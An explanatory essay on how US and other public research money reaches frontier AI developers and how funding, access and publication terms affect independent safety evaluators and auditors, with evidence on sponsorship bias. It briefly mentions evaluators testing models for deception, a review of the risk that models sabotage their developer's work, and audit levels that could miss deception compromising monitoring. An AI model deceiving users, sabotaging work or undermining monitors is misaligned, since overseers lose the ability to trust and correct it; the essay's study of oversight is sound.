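# Public research funding for frontier AI developers and its effects on independent safety scrutiny

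## How public research money reaches AI developers

Public research funding is government money for research. Governments can provide it through grants, contracts, prizes, or purchases of computing time or AI model use. They now direct more of it toward AI, and some of that money could go to frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general AI models.

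Researchers at universities, nonprofits and government institutes also study frontier AI developers. They test the companies' models, audit their safety claims and publish what they find, whether or not it is favorable. This work is independent safety scrutiny as long as the developer does not control the researchers' income, access or right to publish. Some of these researchers depend on the same public budgets that could fund the developers, which raises the question of whether giving more public money to developers would leave fewer people able to check them.

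Much depends on how money gets from a government to a company, and on how much of it actually does.

### Funders, performers and routes

Most governments run some laboratories themselves and pay other organisations to do the rest of the research they want. The agency that pays is the funder, and the organisation that does the work is the performer. In the United States this arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the engineer Vannevar Bush ran the government's science office. According to *A New Endless Frontier* (2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the office signed some 2,500 contracts with universities and companies, worth more than $536 million, instead of building government laboratories. It paid their overheads and left the scientists to manage the work. In 1945 Bush proposed a peacetime version, with steady grants and contracts to institutions that the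 government does not run.

Companies have carried out publicly funded research from the beginning, so a public payment to one is not unusual in itself. But the balance of money has changed. In *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report to President Trump from the White House science office, Michael Kratsios (2026) puts company spending on research and development at around $700 billion a year. That is more than triple what government and higher education spend together.

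Public money can reach a frontier developer by five routes, which differ a good deal in how easy they are to see.

A grant pays for a project that the recipient proposed. Reviewers rank the proposals, and the winner usually owes the agency reports and publications rather than a product. Agencies publish lists of winners, so this route is the most visible. Grants are small by company standards. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health, which funds US medical research, is typically $250,000 a year, according to Kratsios. That amount helps support a professor and a few students but would make no difference to a company that trains frontier models.

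Under a research contract, the government specifies what it wants and pays for delivery. American agencies also use a looser type of agreement called an "other transaction", which the National Science Foundation (NSF) describes as neither an ordinary procurement contract nor financial assistance. The two sides can negotiate many of its terms, and payments are often made when milestones are met.

Purchases of model use are much harder to trace. Suppose a university wins a $600,000 grant to study enzymes and spends $60,000 of it on access to a developer's model. The public record shows an award to the university, but a tenth of the money has gone to the developer as ordinary sales revenue. No reviewer at the agency compared the developer with other possible recipients.

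Joint projects with national laboratories often involve little or no cash. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 such laboratories, and a company can sign an agreement to work with their scientists. The laboratory gets early use of the company's models, while the company gets expert users, hard problems to test the models on and a standing relationship with the DOE. In December 2025 Google DeepMind promised scientists at all 17 laboratories accelerated access to its science models, as PYMNTS reported in *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*. In the same report, OpenAI pointed to models it had already deployed in the laboratories.

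The remaining route is public computing contracts. A government that builds a supercomputer or rents cloud capacity for its researchers pays chipmakers and cloud companies, most of which are not frontier developers. Google is an exception because it both sells cloud computing and builds frontier models, so a cloud contract with Google strengthens a frontier developer.

### The White House report

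Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent *Science: A New Golden Age* to the president on 21 July 2026 as a successor to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report. He argues that American science has come to depend on "a narrow set of legacy institutions". He wants federal agencies to back individual scientists, support a wider range of performers and choose among them in faster and more varied ways, including prizes, grants decided in 48 hours, and "golden tickets" that let one reviewer save a proposal the rest of the panel dislikes. He also wants closer ties with industry.

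This falls short of a plan to fund frontier developers. Kratsios compares types of institution across seven kinds of work in a table, and rates corporate laboratories as well suited to only one, developing proprietary products. He gives them his lowest rating for curiosity-driven research, public data and infrastructure, and mission-driven science in the public interest. The new research organizations he describes in most detail are nonprofits that assemble a team, solve one bottleneck and dissolve.

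Kratsios also recommends opening more federal laboratories and test sites to companies, and using other transactions to let them help design research directions. The second recommendation is relevant to safety even when no money is exchanged, because companies that help set research directions have some say over which questions researchers study.

Critics read the report as an attack on universities. Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's 'golden age of science' report* (2026) describes a plan to cut university grants and invest heavily in industry and nonprofits, and quotes the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy, who thinks the administration wants to "destroy universities". Tech Policy Press ran a commentary titled *OSTP Vision for Science Is a Golden Age for Corporations*. Kratsios's summary is milder. It sets no target for how agencies should split the money, and his introduction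 calls universities essential for training scientists and pursuing fundamental questions. But the administration has also proposed deep cuts to the science agencies for 2027, and when a budget shrinks, money for new recipients has to come from existing ones.

Agencies had 90 days to file action plans and must follow the report's guidance in their budget requests for 2028, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age" Report* (2026). Congress still decides how much money they receive.

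### NSF X-Labs

The X-Labs programme is the clearest attempt so far to create new research performers. In May 2026 NSF announced $1.5 billion over ten years for independent teams that pursue a specific technical breakthrough outside traditional institutions. A team first gets up to $1.5 million for nine to twelve months of planning. If it passes review, it can receive $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years, with a possible renewal, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. Spread evenly, the budget is $150 million a year, enough for three teams at $50 million each or fifteen at $10 million.

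A frontier developer would be a poor candidate. Any responsible US organisation may apply for a planning award, but the original call for proposals listed strict conditions for the larger awards. The team must control its own spending, research direction, hiring and inventions, and no parent organisation may hold a veto. A group inside OpenAI, for example, would have to own its inventions independently of OpenAI. The call also excludes technologies that already attract substantial industry or venture investment, and few attract more than general AI models.

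The barrier has since become less strict. R&D World found that NSF had renamed its independence "test" an "assessment", and an NSF adviser described it as "not a set of bright-line rules". AI developers could also receive the money indirectly, since an X-Lab may hire subcontractors, with whom NSF has no direct contract, and may presumably buy model use like any other research group. One of the programme's five topics is "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems" ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), and teams working on it might well want a frontier model.

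None of this had happened by early December 2026. NSF planned to start the first planning awards that month and had listed no winners on its programme page.

The reasoning behind X-Labs conflicts with relying on frontier developers. The name and much of the design match a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP argued that ordinary grants suit one professor with one project, while ambitious AI work in science needs standing teams of engineers and far more compute (the processing power needed to train, run or test AI models). It rejected the option of leaving this work to companies, arguing that the incentives of firms such as Google and OpenAI center on products and shareholder value.

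### The Genesis Mission and its two price tags

Frontier developers are much more closely involved in the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by combining AI models with the national laboratories' supercomputers, instruments and data. DOE builds the shared platform, and more than 15 agencies now take part. In July 2026 DOE selected 278 projects in the first round of awards.

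Published funding figures for that round differ widely. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), a guide for applicants, lists $293.76 million in expected funding from past and current budgets. Mark Skinner (2026), writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, described 278 awards "sharing up to $5 billion".

DOE's award sizes make $293.76 million a more likely total for the round than $5 billion. DOE set small awards at $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and expected most first-year awards to be small. The largest project, on nuclear energy, gets $60 million over three years. If the other 277 projects were all small, the round would cost about $199 million to $268 million, which is within the $293.76 million total. A $5 billion total would mean an average of $18 million per project, more than DOE's estimate of $6 million to $15 million for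 a typical large award.

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the $5 billion as the total of federal commitments across all the agencies, not just DOE. These commitments include awards, future funding calls, datasets and research facilities. Skinner's article lists some of those announced alongside the DOE awards. NSF put $400 million into 20 automated laboratories and offered two other sums of $83 million and $100 million. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, planned more than $200 million for 2026 and $1.3 billion for 2027.

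Outside the first round, DOE also announced over $320 million in December 2025 for the mission's AI capabilities, including initial work on the shared platform (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025). In October 2026 it added twelve large awards worth $159 million and six small ones (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The large awards run for three years, and their later instalments depend on Congress.

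### Three measures of concentration

Concentration here means that a few frontier developers account for a rising share of public research funding, or of the research that depends on one supplier. One number cannot capture it, as the Genesis figures illustrate. The counts come from the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from them.

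| Type of institution | Awards led | Share of awards | Participating institutions | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 60% | 142 | 42% |
| National laboratories | 87 | 31% | 16 | 5% |
| Companies | 19 | 7% | 157 | 46% |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 1% | 13 | 4% |
| Other | 0 | 0% | 14 | 4% |

The obvious measure is the number of awards led, and companies lead very few. Those that DOE and the trade press have singled out as leaders are specialist firms. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) names three fusion companies, Acceleron Fusion, Realta Fusion and Shine Technologies. Commonwealth Fusion Systems leads one of the October awards.

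Companies are the largest group of participants, at 46%. One reason is that DOE required applicants for large awards to include a national laboratory and an industry partner, but only encouraged them to include a university or nonprofit. Small teams did not need a company. The 46% overstates the companies' role, though, because the table counts each institution once, however many projects it joins. Sixteen national laboratories lead 87 awards, while many of the 157 companies may have a minor part in only one.

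Neither count measures money received. DOE has not published a split by type of institution, and Nuclear News pointed out that its July announcement gave no total for the awards. DOE's guide for applicants offers a rough ceiling, as it envisaged that the companies in a project could together get up to 20% of the project's requested budget. Applied to the whole $293.76 million, that would be about $59 million for 157 companies, or some $370,000 each. Some get nothing, since DOE allowed unfunded partners as long as they contributed ideas. Companies that take money must cover at least a fifth of the cost of their own part of the research. They can do so with staff time, services or other help instead of cash, according to the Department of Energy's *Informational Webinar* (2026).

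A programme's dependence on developers as suppliers is a third, separate measure, and it can be high even when developers lead few awards and receive little of the money. A hundred university teams could each win a grant, spend none of it with a developer, and run all their experiments on free access to the same company's model. That company would lead no awards and receive no public money, but it could stop all hundred projects by changing its terms.

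Genesis creates some dependence on industry partners. DOE gives its award winners AI models and software that these partners make available. In the webinar, DOE declined to guarantee teams the computing they would need, and expected national laboratories, private partners or both to supply it. It also added the availability of computing to the factors it could consider when choosing projects. The dependence is limited because DOE has promised to keep Genesis products free of ties to any one system design and has taken steps to release models with open weights, which researchers can download and run themselves. DOE has not published how many of the 278 teams rely on each company's models.

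### Support in the other direction

So far, the most visible flow between frontier developers and Genesis has been from the companies to the government. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists the first partners, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The partners signed memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to work together and are not payments.

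In July 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) reported that partners had committed more than $800 million in computing credits, model access, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. In October eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Lindsey Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026). That is about eight times what DOE had budgeted for its first call.

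Two chipmakers, Nvidia ($1 billion) and AMD ($500 million), account for most of the total. OpenAI pledged $200 million, or 8%. Anthropic and Google are among the remaining eight companies, which share about $700 million. These sums are an imperfect measure of support, because a credit with a list price of one dollar may cost the company that grants it much less, and its value to a researcher depends on whether the researcher wanted that product.

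In *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, Pat Host (2026) asked Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, why companies give so much away. Sengupta said they bear the costs now, including the business they forgo, and expect to earn the money back later. He also thought the arrangement was less about money than about building something together, though companies could have both motives. A scientist who has built a laboratory's routines around one company's model is likely to become a customer when the credits run out.

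There is little evidence that frontier developers take part in the awards themselves. The DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) summarises 58 of the projects and names their partners. Google is one of four institutions working with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on a water and energy model. Nvidia is named in at least two projects, and the chipmakers AMD and Cerebras are also named. The summary does not show whether Google is paid for its part.

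The largest known awards come from outside science budgets. In mid-2025 the Department of Defense signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes with national security uses. The companies may receive less than that, and the money only marginally counts as research funding because it buys tools for the military. The agreements are relevant mainly because they give the government a stake in the same companies.

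Frontier developers have become suppliers to American public science, on a scale that rivals the public budgets involved. Universities and national laboratories lead more than nine in ten of the first Genesis awards. A large shift of public research money to frontier developers is possible, since the White House has argued for a wider range of performers and closer work with industry, and it has the funding instruments to pay companies more. The published awards do not yet show that shift.

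### Other governments

Japan became the first foreign partner in Genesis through a $1 billion partnership between DOE and the Japanese science and industry ministries. *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Kristen Smith, 2026) dates the partnership to June 2026. If Japanese scientists use the same platform, they will use the same suppliers. Canada has gone further toward paying a developer directly. In December 2024 its government committed up to C$240 million to help Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models, obtain computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre. Cohere is much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and Canada wanted to keep a domestic developer in the country. Funding the developer was therefore the purpose of the Canadian policy, whereas in Genesis it would be a by-product.

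### The argument in five premises

The worry about all this usually comes as a general unease about public money and powerful companies. It is easier to test as an argument with separate steps:

1. Public research money would move from outside researchers to frontier developers.
2. Researchers with ties to an interested party report findings that are kinder to that party.
3. They also avoid questions whose answers the party would not welcome.
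4. Independent safety scrutiny needs public money, and no other source would replace what it lost.
5. A government that has invested in the developers examines them less closely itself.

If all five hold, the public would know less about the risks of the most capable models while paying more toward them.

The argument can fail at several steps. If the money is never diverted to developers, or if philanthropists replace what outside researchers lose, those researchers are no worse off. If developers' own safety research produces more favourable findings or avoids some questions, that matters because it affects whether this research could replace the work that outsiders stopped doing. The claim about government could hold even if no university lost a grant, since officials may become attached to a supplier that has given their programme hundreds of millions of dollars in credits.

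Genesis also shows that the first step would have to be indirect. Most of the projects DOE has described concern subjects like enzymes, rainfall, minerals and reactors, so a company that joins one does not take a grant away from researchers who test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The loss would come through the overall budget, if agencies paid for Genesis by trimming the programmes that outside researchers depend on.

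The case for funding the developers anyway rests mostly on access and speed. Frontier developers hold the compute and the models, so outsiders can do little research on the newest systems, including safety research, unless developers give them access. Public money spent with a developer might buy that access. Kratsios says some federal grants take nearly two years from submission to award, and a frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time. A safety team inside the company can find and correct a fault while an outside group is still waiting for a decision on its application.

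## What makes safety scrutiny independent and who pays for it

People often call an evaluator independent when the developer does not pay it. But a company that pays a researcher nothing can still refuse access to a model or insist on approving the paper. Five questions cover the main ways a developer can gain influence:

- Payment: who covers the salaries and the computing bills?
- Access: who decides whether the researchers can use a model, and how much of it they can see?
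- Questions: who chooses what they study and which methods they use?
- Publication: who can block, delay or edit the results?
- Careers: whose goodwill do the researchers need for their next job?

An outside body passes each test if the developer it examines does not hold that power. Most bodies pass some and fail others.

METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it is less independent in its access to models and in what it can publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could redact its own non-public information, or withdraw silently before agreeing to any disclosure. METR acknowledges that its need for good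 working relationships influenced these terms. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central.

A safety researcher employed by a developer has excellent access, but the developer pays their salary and can veto their papers. A professor who buys an ordinary account doesn't depend on the developer for funding and can choose what to study and publish, but sees only what any customer sees. Some security tests also break the account's terms of use, which is one reason *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

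### Who does what

The most common kind of scrutiny is testing a model. Evaluators measure what it can do, such as write working attack code, and what it tends to do, such as deceive its users. They may also try to break its safeguards (red-teaming). METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio all do this work, with Apollo specialising in deception and SecureBio in biological risks. Government institutes test models too, but they do not expect to do all the testing themselves. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of AI.

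A full audit covers the company as well as its models, including whether the developer follows its own safety policies, how it protects its models from theft and who can stop a release. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no such audits existed yet, although a few reviews came close to the most basic version. One was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank, is working out how to make such audits effective and universal, according to its launch announcement, Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*.

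Critical academic research mostly uses public products and information. Academics don't need a company's invitation to show that a popular safety test is flawed or that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, so this work is easier to expand than audits. It also covers how companies assess themselves. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice of companies writing their own tests and grading themselves.

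Incident investigators need logs, internal messages and interviews with staff, and the developer usually controls access to all three. METR lists incident investigations among the work it does with developers.

A public grant can pay for most of what an academic critic needs, but an auditor or incident investigator also needs the AI developer's cooperation.

### Budgets and payment rules

Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier models.

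METR is funded mainly by donations. Its donors include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, so it already receives some public money. METR refuses donations from frontier developers and their employees, and its *Why donate?* describes a wide range of independent donors as a safeguard. However, it uses large amounts of free model access from developers.

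Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks its clients for the market rate, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in more established industries. It turns down work where the fee depends on the result, accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation.

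Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It raised money from investors and set up a product team to build tools that monitor AI agents, at first for companies at the forefront of developing or using them. A frontier developer could therefore be both a subject of Apollo's tests and a customer for its software. The published rule on grants and investments does not mention product sales. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. It still expects philanthropists to pay for some of its research.

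AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, towards a target of $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. That target is about $6.5 million a year, or more than $460,000 per employee, including costs other than pay. This work is expensive partly because of competition for staff. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with frontier developers for the people it needs.

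AISI is much larger. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million (about $80 million) a year from then until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, twice the planned annual budget (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026.

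The British government, not the developers, funds AISI, but AISI still relies on access agreements with them. The government also accepts the developers' help elsewhere. According to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity initiative. The credits are not for AISI, but their face value is more than three times its planned annual budget.

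University groups rarely publish separate accounts. Their funding usually combines government grants, foundation gifts and free computing, and it comes project by project. As a rough guide to scale, a standard US medical research grant provides $250,000 a year. The foundation Coefficient Giving gave about ninety times that amount, $22.7 million, in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

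Free access also reaches people new to the field. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, lists an estimated $120,000 worth of ChatGPT and Codex access from OpenAI on its *Financial Transparency* page.

### Refusing cash but accepting credits

AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). An auditor who depends on client fees has a reason to please the client even when the fee does not depend on the result, because the next contract might. Refusing cash mainly protects AVERI's ability to pay its staff if it publishes a harsh finding and loses the developer's credits.

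Credits are still worth money, since a thorough test can involve running a model thousands of times. Suppose an evaluator has $6.5 million in cash and uses another $1 million in credits. If the developer withdraws the credits, the evaluator loses about 13% of its resources. It could cope by raising more money or running fewer tests. But if the developer also closes access to an unreleased model, the evaluator can't buy that access elsewhere. AVERI's rule therefore addresses financial pressure better than pressure from access.

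Donors can reduce researchers' dependence on developers' credits by paying for computing directly. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for this purpose. A researcher with such a budget can buy model use like any other customer, without relying on free credits that the developer could withdraw. Paying does not solve every problem. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on an evaluator's test data. A model trained on the questions may do well on the next test without being any safer.

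AVERI refuses money from AI companies but not from their employees, some of whom were among its early donors, according to The Decoder. METR would have had to turn away any who worked at frontier developers. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after seven years at OpenAI, says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, since an employee who funds a critic may be acting against their own financial interest. But many employees hold shares in their company, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that interest or the wish for accountability is stronger. METR's rule excludes some sincere donors but avoids the need to judge their motives.

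### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how confident people can be in an auditor's conclusion. A company could therefore receive a very bad report at a high level. Audits at higher levels take longer, use more inside information and accept fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Typical length and access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
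|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system and limited internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months; a partial view of how models work, safety documents and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
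| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon, and Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

An AAL-1 auditor, relying heavily on the company's own statements, might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor would also repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, check that the model being examined is the one customers use, and interview staff about whether they follow the written rules. An AAL-3 auditor could watch major training runs and releases as they happen. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and should give reliable results even if the company is trying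 hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.

The higher levels also look beyond a single product, because an accurate audit of one system can still miss risks elsewhere in the company. For example, a developer's public chatbot may be well protected while its engineers use a more capable internal model with few safeguards, so testing only the chatbot would make the company look safer than it is.

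Independence rules also become stricter at higher levels. AAL-1 requires only standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and requires auditors to avoid depending on one client. At AAL-3 the audited company may not pay the auditor, so Apollo could not carry out an AAL-3 audit under its usual arrangement if the developer were the client.

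Most university groups cannot afford audits at these prices. A year's grant of $250,000 would not cover even the cheapest AAL-1 audit, and AVERI's entire annual target would pay for about six AAL-2 audits. Academics could still contribute as specialists, since Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors to hire subcontractors for subjects such as biology.

### What older industries do differently

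Brundage and colleagues compared AI assessment at the end of 2025 with assessment in finance, aviation, food safety and other established fields. They found that AI developers took part in assessments voluntarily and negotiated a separate, usually confidential contract with each evaluator. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks, while aviation certification takes months. Most tested a model once, even though the company might change it soon after, and few looked at management or safety culture. Companies did not always disclose who had tested their models.

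In the United States, a board created after the Enron accounting scandal sets standards for the firms that audit listed companies and inspects their work. Professional rules often treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Such a threshold would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers to audit. A firm whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its fees from each.

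The older industries have also had serious failures. Enron's auditors missed or tolerated fraud, and regulators let Boeing certify too much of its own work before the two 737 MAX crashes. Brundage and colleagues cite both as warnings about auditors who depend on the companies they check.

Some gaps have narrowed since then. Their survey found that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, saw a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A few months later, four developers gave METR this text in raw form.

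Brundage, who runs AVERI, co-wrote the proposal with others including staff from METR and Apollo, and mandatory audits could bring their organisations more work and influence. That is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend. Their account of current weaknesses is more credible because it includes the limits of their own organisations' work.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessment more modestly, as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the company's expertise "where appropriate". As long as participation is voluntary, the developer decides when outside assessment is appropriate.

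### Donors with interests of their own

Philanthropy may only replace one set of interests with another. Donors have strong views about which AI risks matter, and many evaluators, donors and developers know each other or have worked together. For example, Coefficient Giving funds both AVERI and Epoch AI, and under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it also funded Apollo's launch (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). Another AVERI donor, the AI Underwriting Company, works on insurance for AI risks and could gain business if insurers began to require audits.

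The objection about payment is weaker than it looks, because a donor who wants more work on dangerous models has a different interest from a developer who wants a favourable report. A donor who owns a stake in the developer has both interests, and the donor lists that METR and Epoch publish do not show what their donors own. Relying on one large donor is risky even without such a conflict. Epoch would have trouble replacing $22.7 million if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, whereas METR's income is spread more widely.

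Donors mainly influence which questions researchers study. Someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI will tend to fund research on that risk. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments using non-public information concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. They propose that audits also cover emotional dependence on chatbots, which was not one of those areas of focus. Donors may not be the main cause of this focus, though, because governments also tend to specialise in security risks.

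There is less evidence that donors interfere with publication. The pressure METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report* came from its relationships with developers and would have existed whoever paid METR's salaries. Access to unreleased models also depends on developers, since a foundation can pay for computing but cannot grant that access.

Social ties affect independence mostly through careers. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic next year has a reason to soften criticism of it this year, whether a foundation or a government pays their salary. Many experts also own shares in developers, and excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company they examine and requiring everyone else to disclose theirs.

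Having several kinds of funder with different interests would answer the objection better than switching to developers' money, which would fail the payment test and leave the social ties in place. Public agencies are among the few funders that can pay on the necessary scale.

### A university team with mixed support

Many real arrangements combine public funding with developer involvement. For example, a university team might win a two-year state grant of $600,000 to study whether a developer's model deceives its users. The developer would provide $100,000 in free credits and have a contractual right to review drafts before publication.

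The team's funding is mostly independent of the developer. The state provides six-sevenths of its resources, including all the salaries, and the developer provides the rest as model credits. The team's access to the model is much less independent, because the developer can cancel the credits halfway through the project and leave the researchers with half a data set and no budget to finish it. They would be safer if the grant included $100,000 for model use and they bought it themselves.

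Whether researchers control their own questions depends on the terms of the developer's credits. The developer might offer credits for any research, or only for a project it has approved. Even researchers who can choose any project may end up studying this company's model because it is the one they can use for free. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has published a standard under which evaluators choose their own methods and disclose any financial dependence on the company. A contract could adopt that standard.

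Whether the university team passes the publication test depends on what the company's right to review drafts allows. METR sent companies a draft of its 2026 report a week before publication, for notice rather than approval, and made minor corrections and additions in response. The team would pass with a clause like that, which lets the company point out mistakes without giving it control. It would also pass if the company could remove genuine trade secrets within a fixed period, provided that the paper disclosed the cuts. It would fail if publication required the company's written consent, even if the company never refused, because researchers who know that a company can refuse may soften a finding before they send it.

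A tenured professor on the team can risk annoying the developer, but a doctoral student who wants to work there may not feel free to do so. The university could ask team members to disclose job applications and shareholdings, and exclude anyone negotiating with the developer from work on the final conclusions.

This team is partly independent, and the state grant is its main protection. If the developer objects to a paper and withdraws its credits, the researchers still have their salaries and can study another model. If the state cut the grant and the developer replaced it, they could run the same experiments under the same contract, but they could then lose their jobs in a dispute over a draft.

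## Sponsorship bias and research findings

The argument's second premise is that researchers with ties to an interested party report findings that are more favourable to it. This tendency, called sponsorship bias, is easiest to study in medicine because most clinical trial reports name their funders and trials of similar treatments tend to measure similar things. Analysts can therefore compare how often trials with and without company funding favour the product. AI safety research is younger and much less uniform, so most of the evidence has to come from older fields.

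### Medicine, tobacco and soft drinks

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. It includes 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

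Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as non-industry studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, 29 papers). If 50 in every 100 non-industry studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

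AI safety research is mostly about harms, but the review has little evidence about them. Only four papers compared how the two kinds of study reported harms. The pooled ratio was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a bias in either direction or none.

Research on tobacco is more useful here because the dispute was about whether the product did harm. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing. Of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking was harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry.

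Barnes and Bero then controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. An industry tie was the only factor associated with the "harmless" conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (16.4 to 476.5). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 88 would, for example, raise a probability from 10% to about 91%, not make it 88 times as large. The interval is very wide, but even its lower end is a large effect.

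Food research falls somewhere between the two. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) covers 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. The people who judged the conclusions did not know who had funded the articles, and the person who classified the sponsors did not know the conclusions. Articles funded entirely by industry had 7.61 times the odds of a favourable rather than unfavourable conclusion as articles with no industry funding (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 45.73).

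The contrast was sharpest among the 35 studies that gave people a drink, or exposed human tissue to one, and measured the response. None of the 16 studies that industry alone had funded reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the other 19 (Katan, 2007, *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*). These numbers are small, and 95 of the 206 articles declared no funding source, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

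The difference between fields probably comes partly from what the sponsors needed. Tobacco companies needed a particular answer to one question, and that answer was false. Drug companies sell many products, and some of them work, so an honest trial will often give the sponsor the result it wants.

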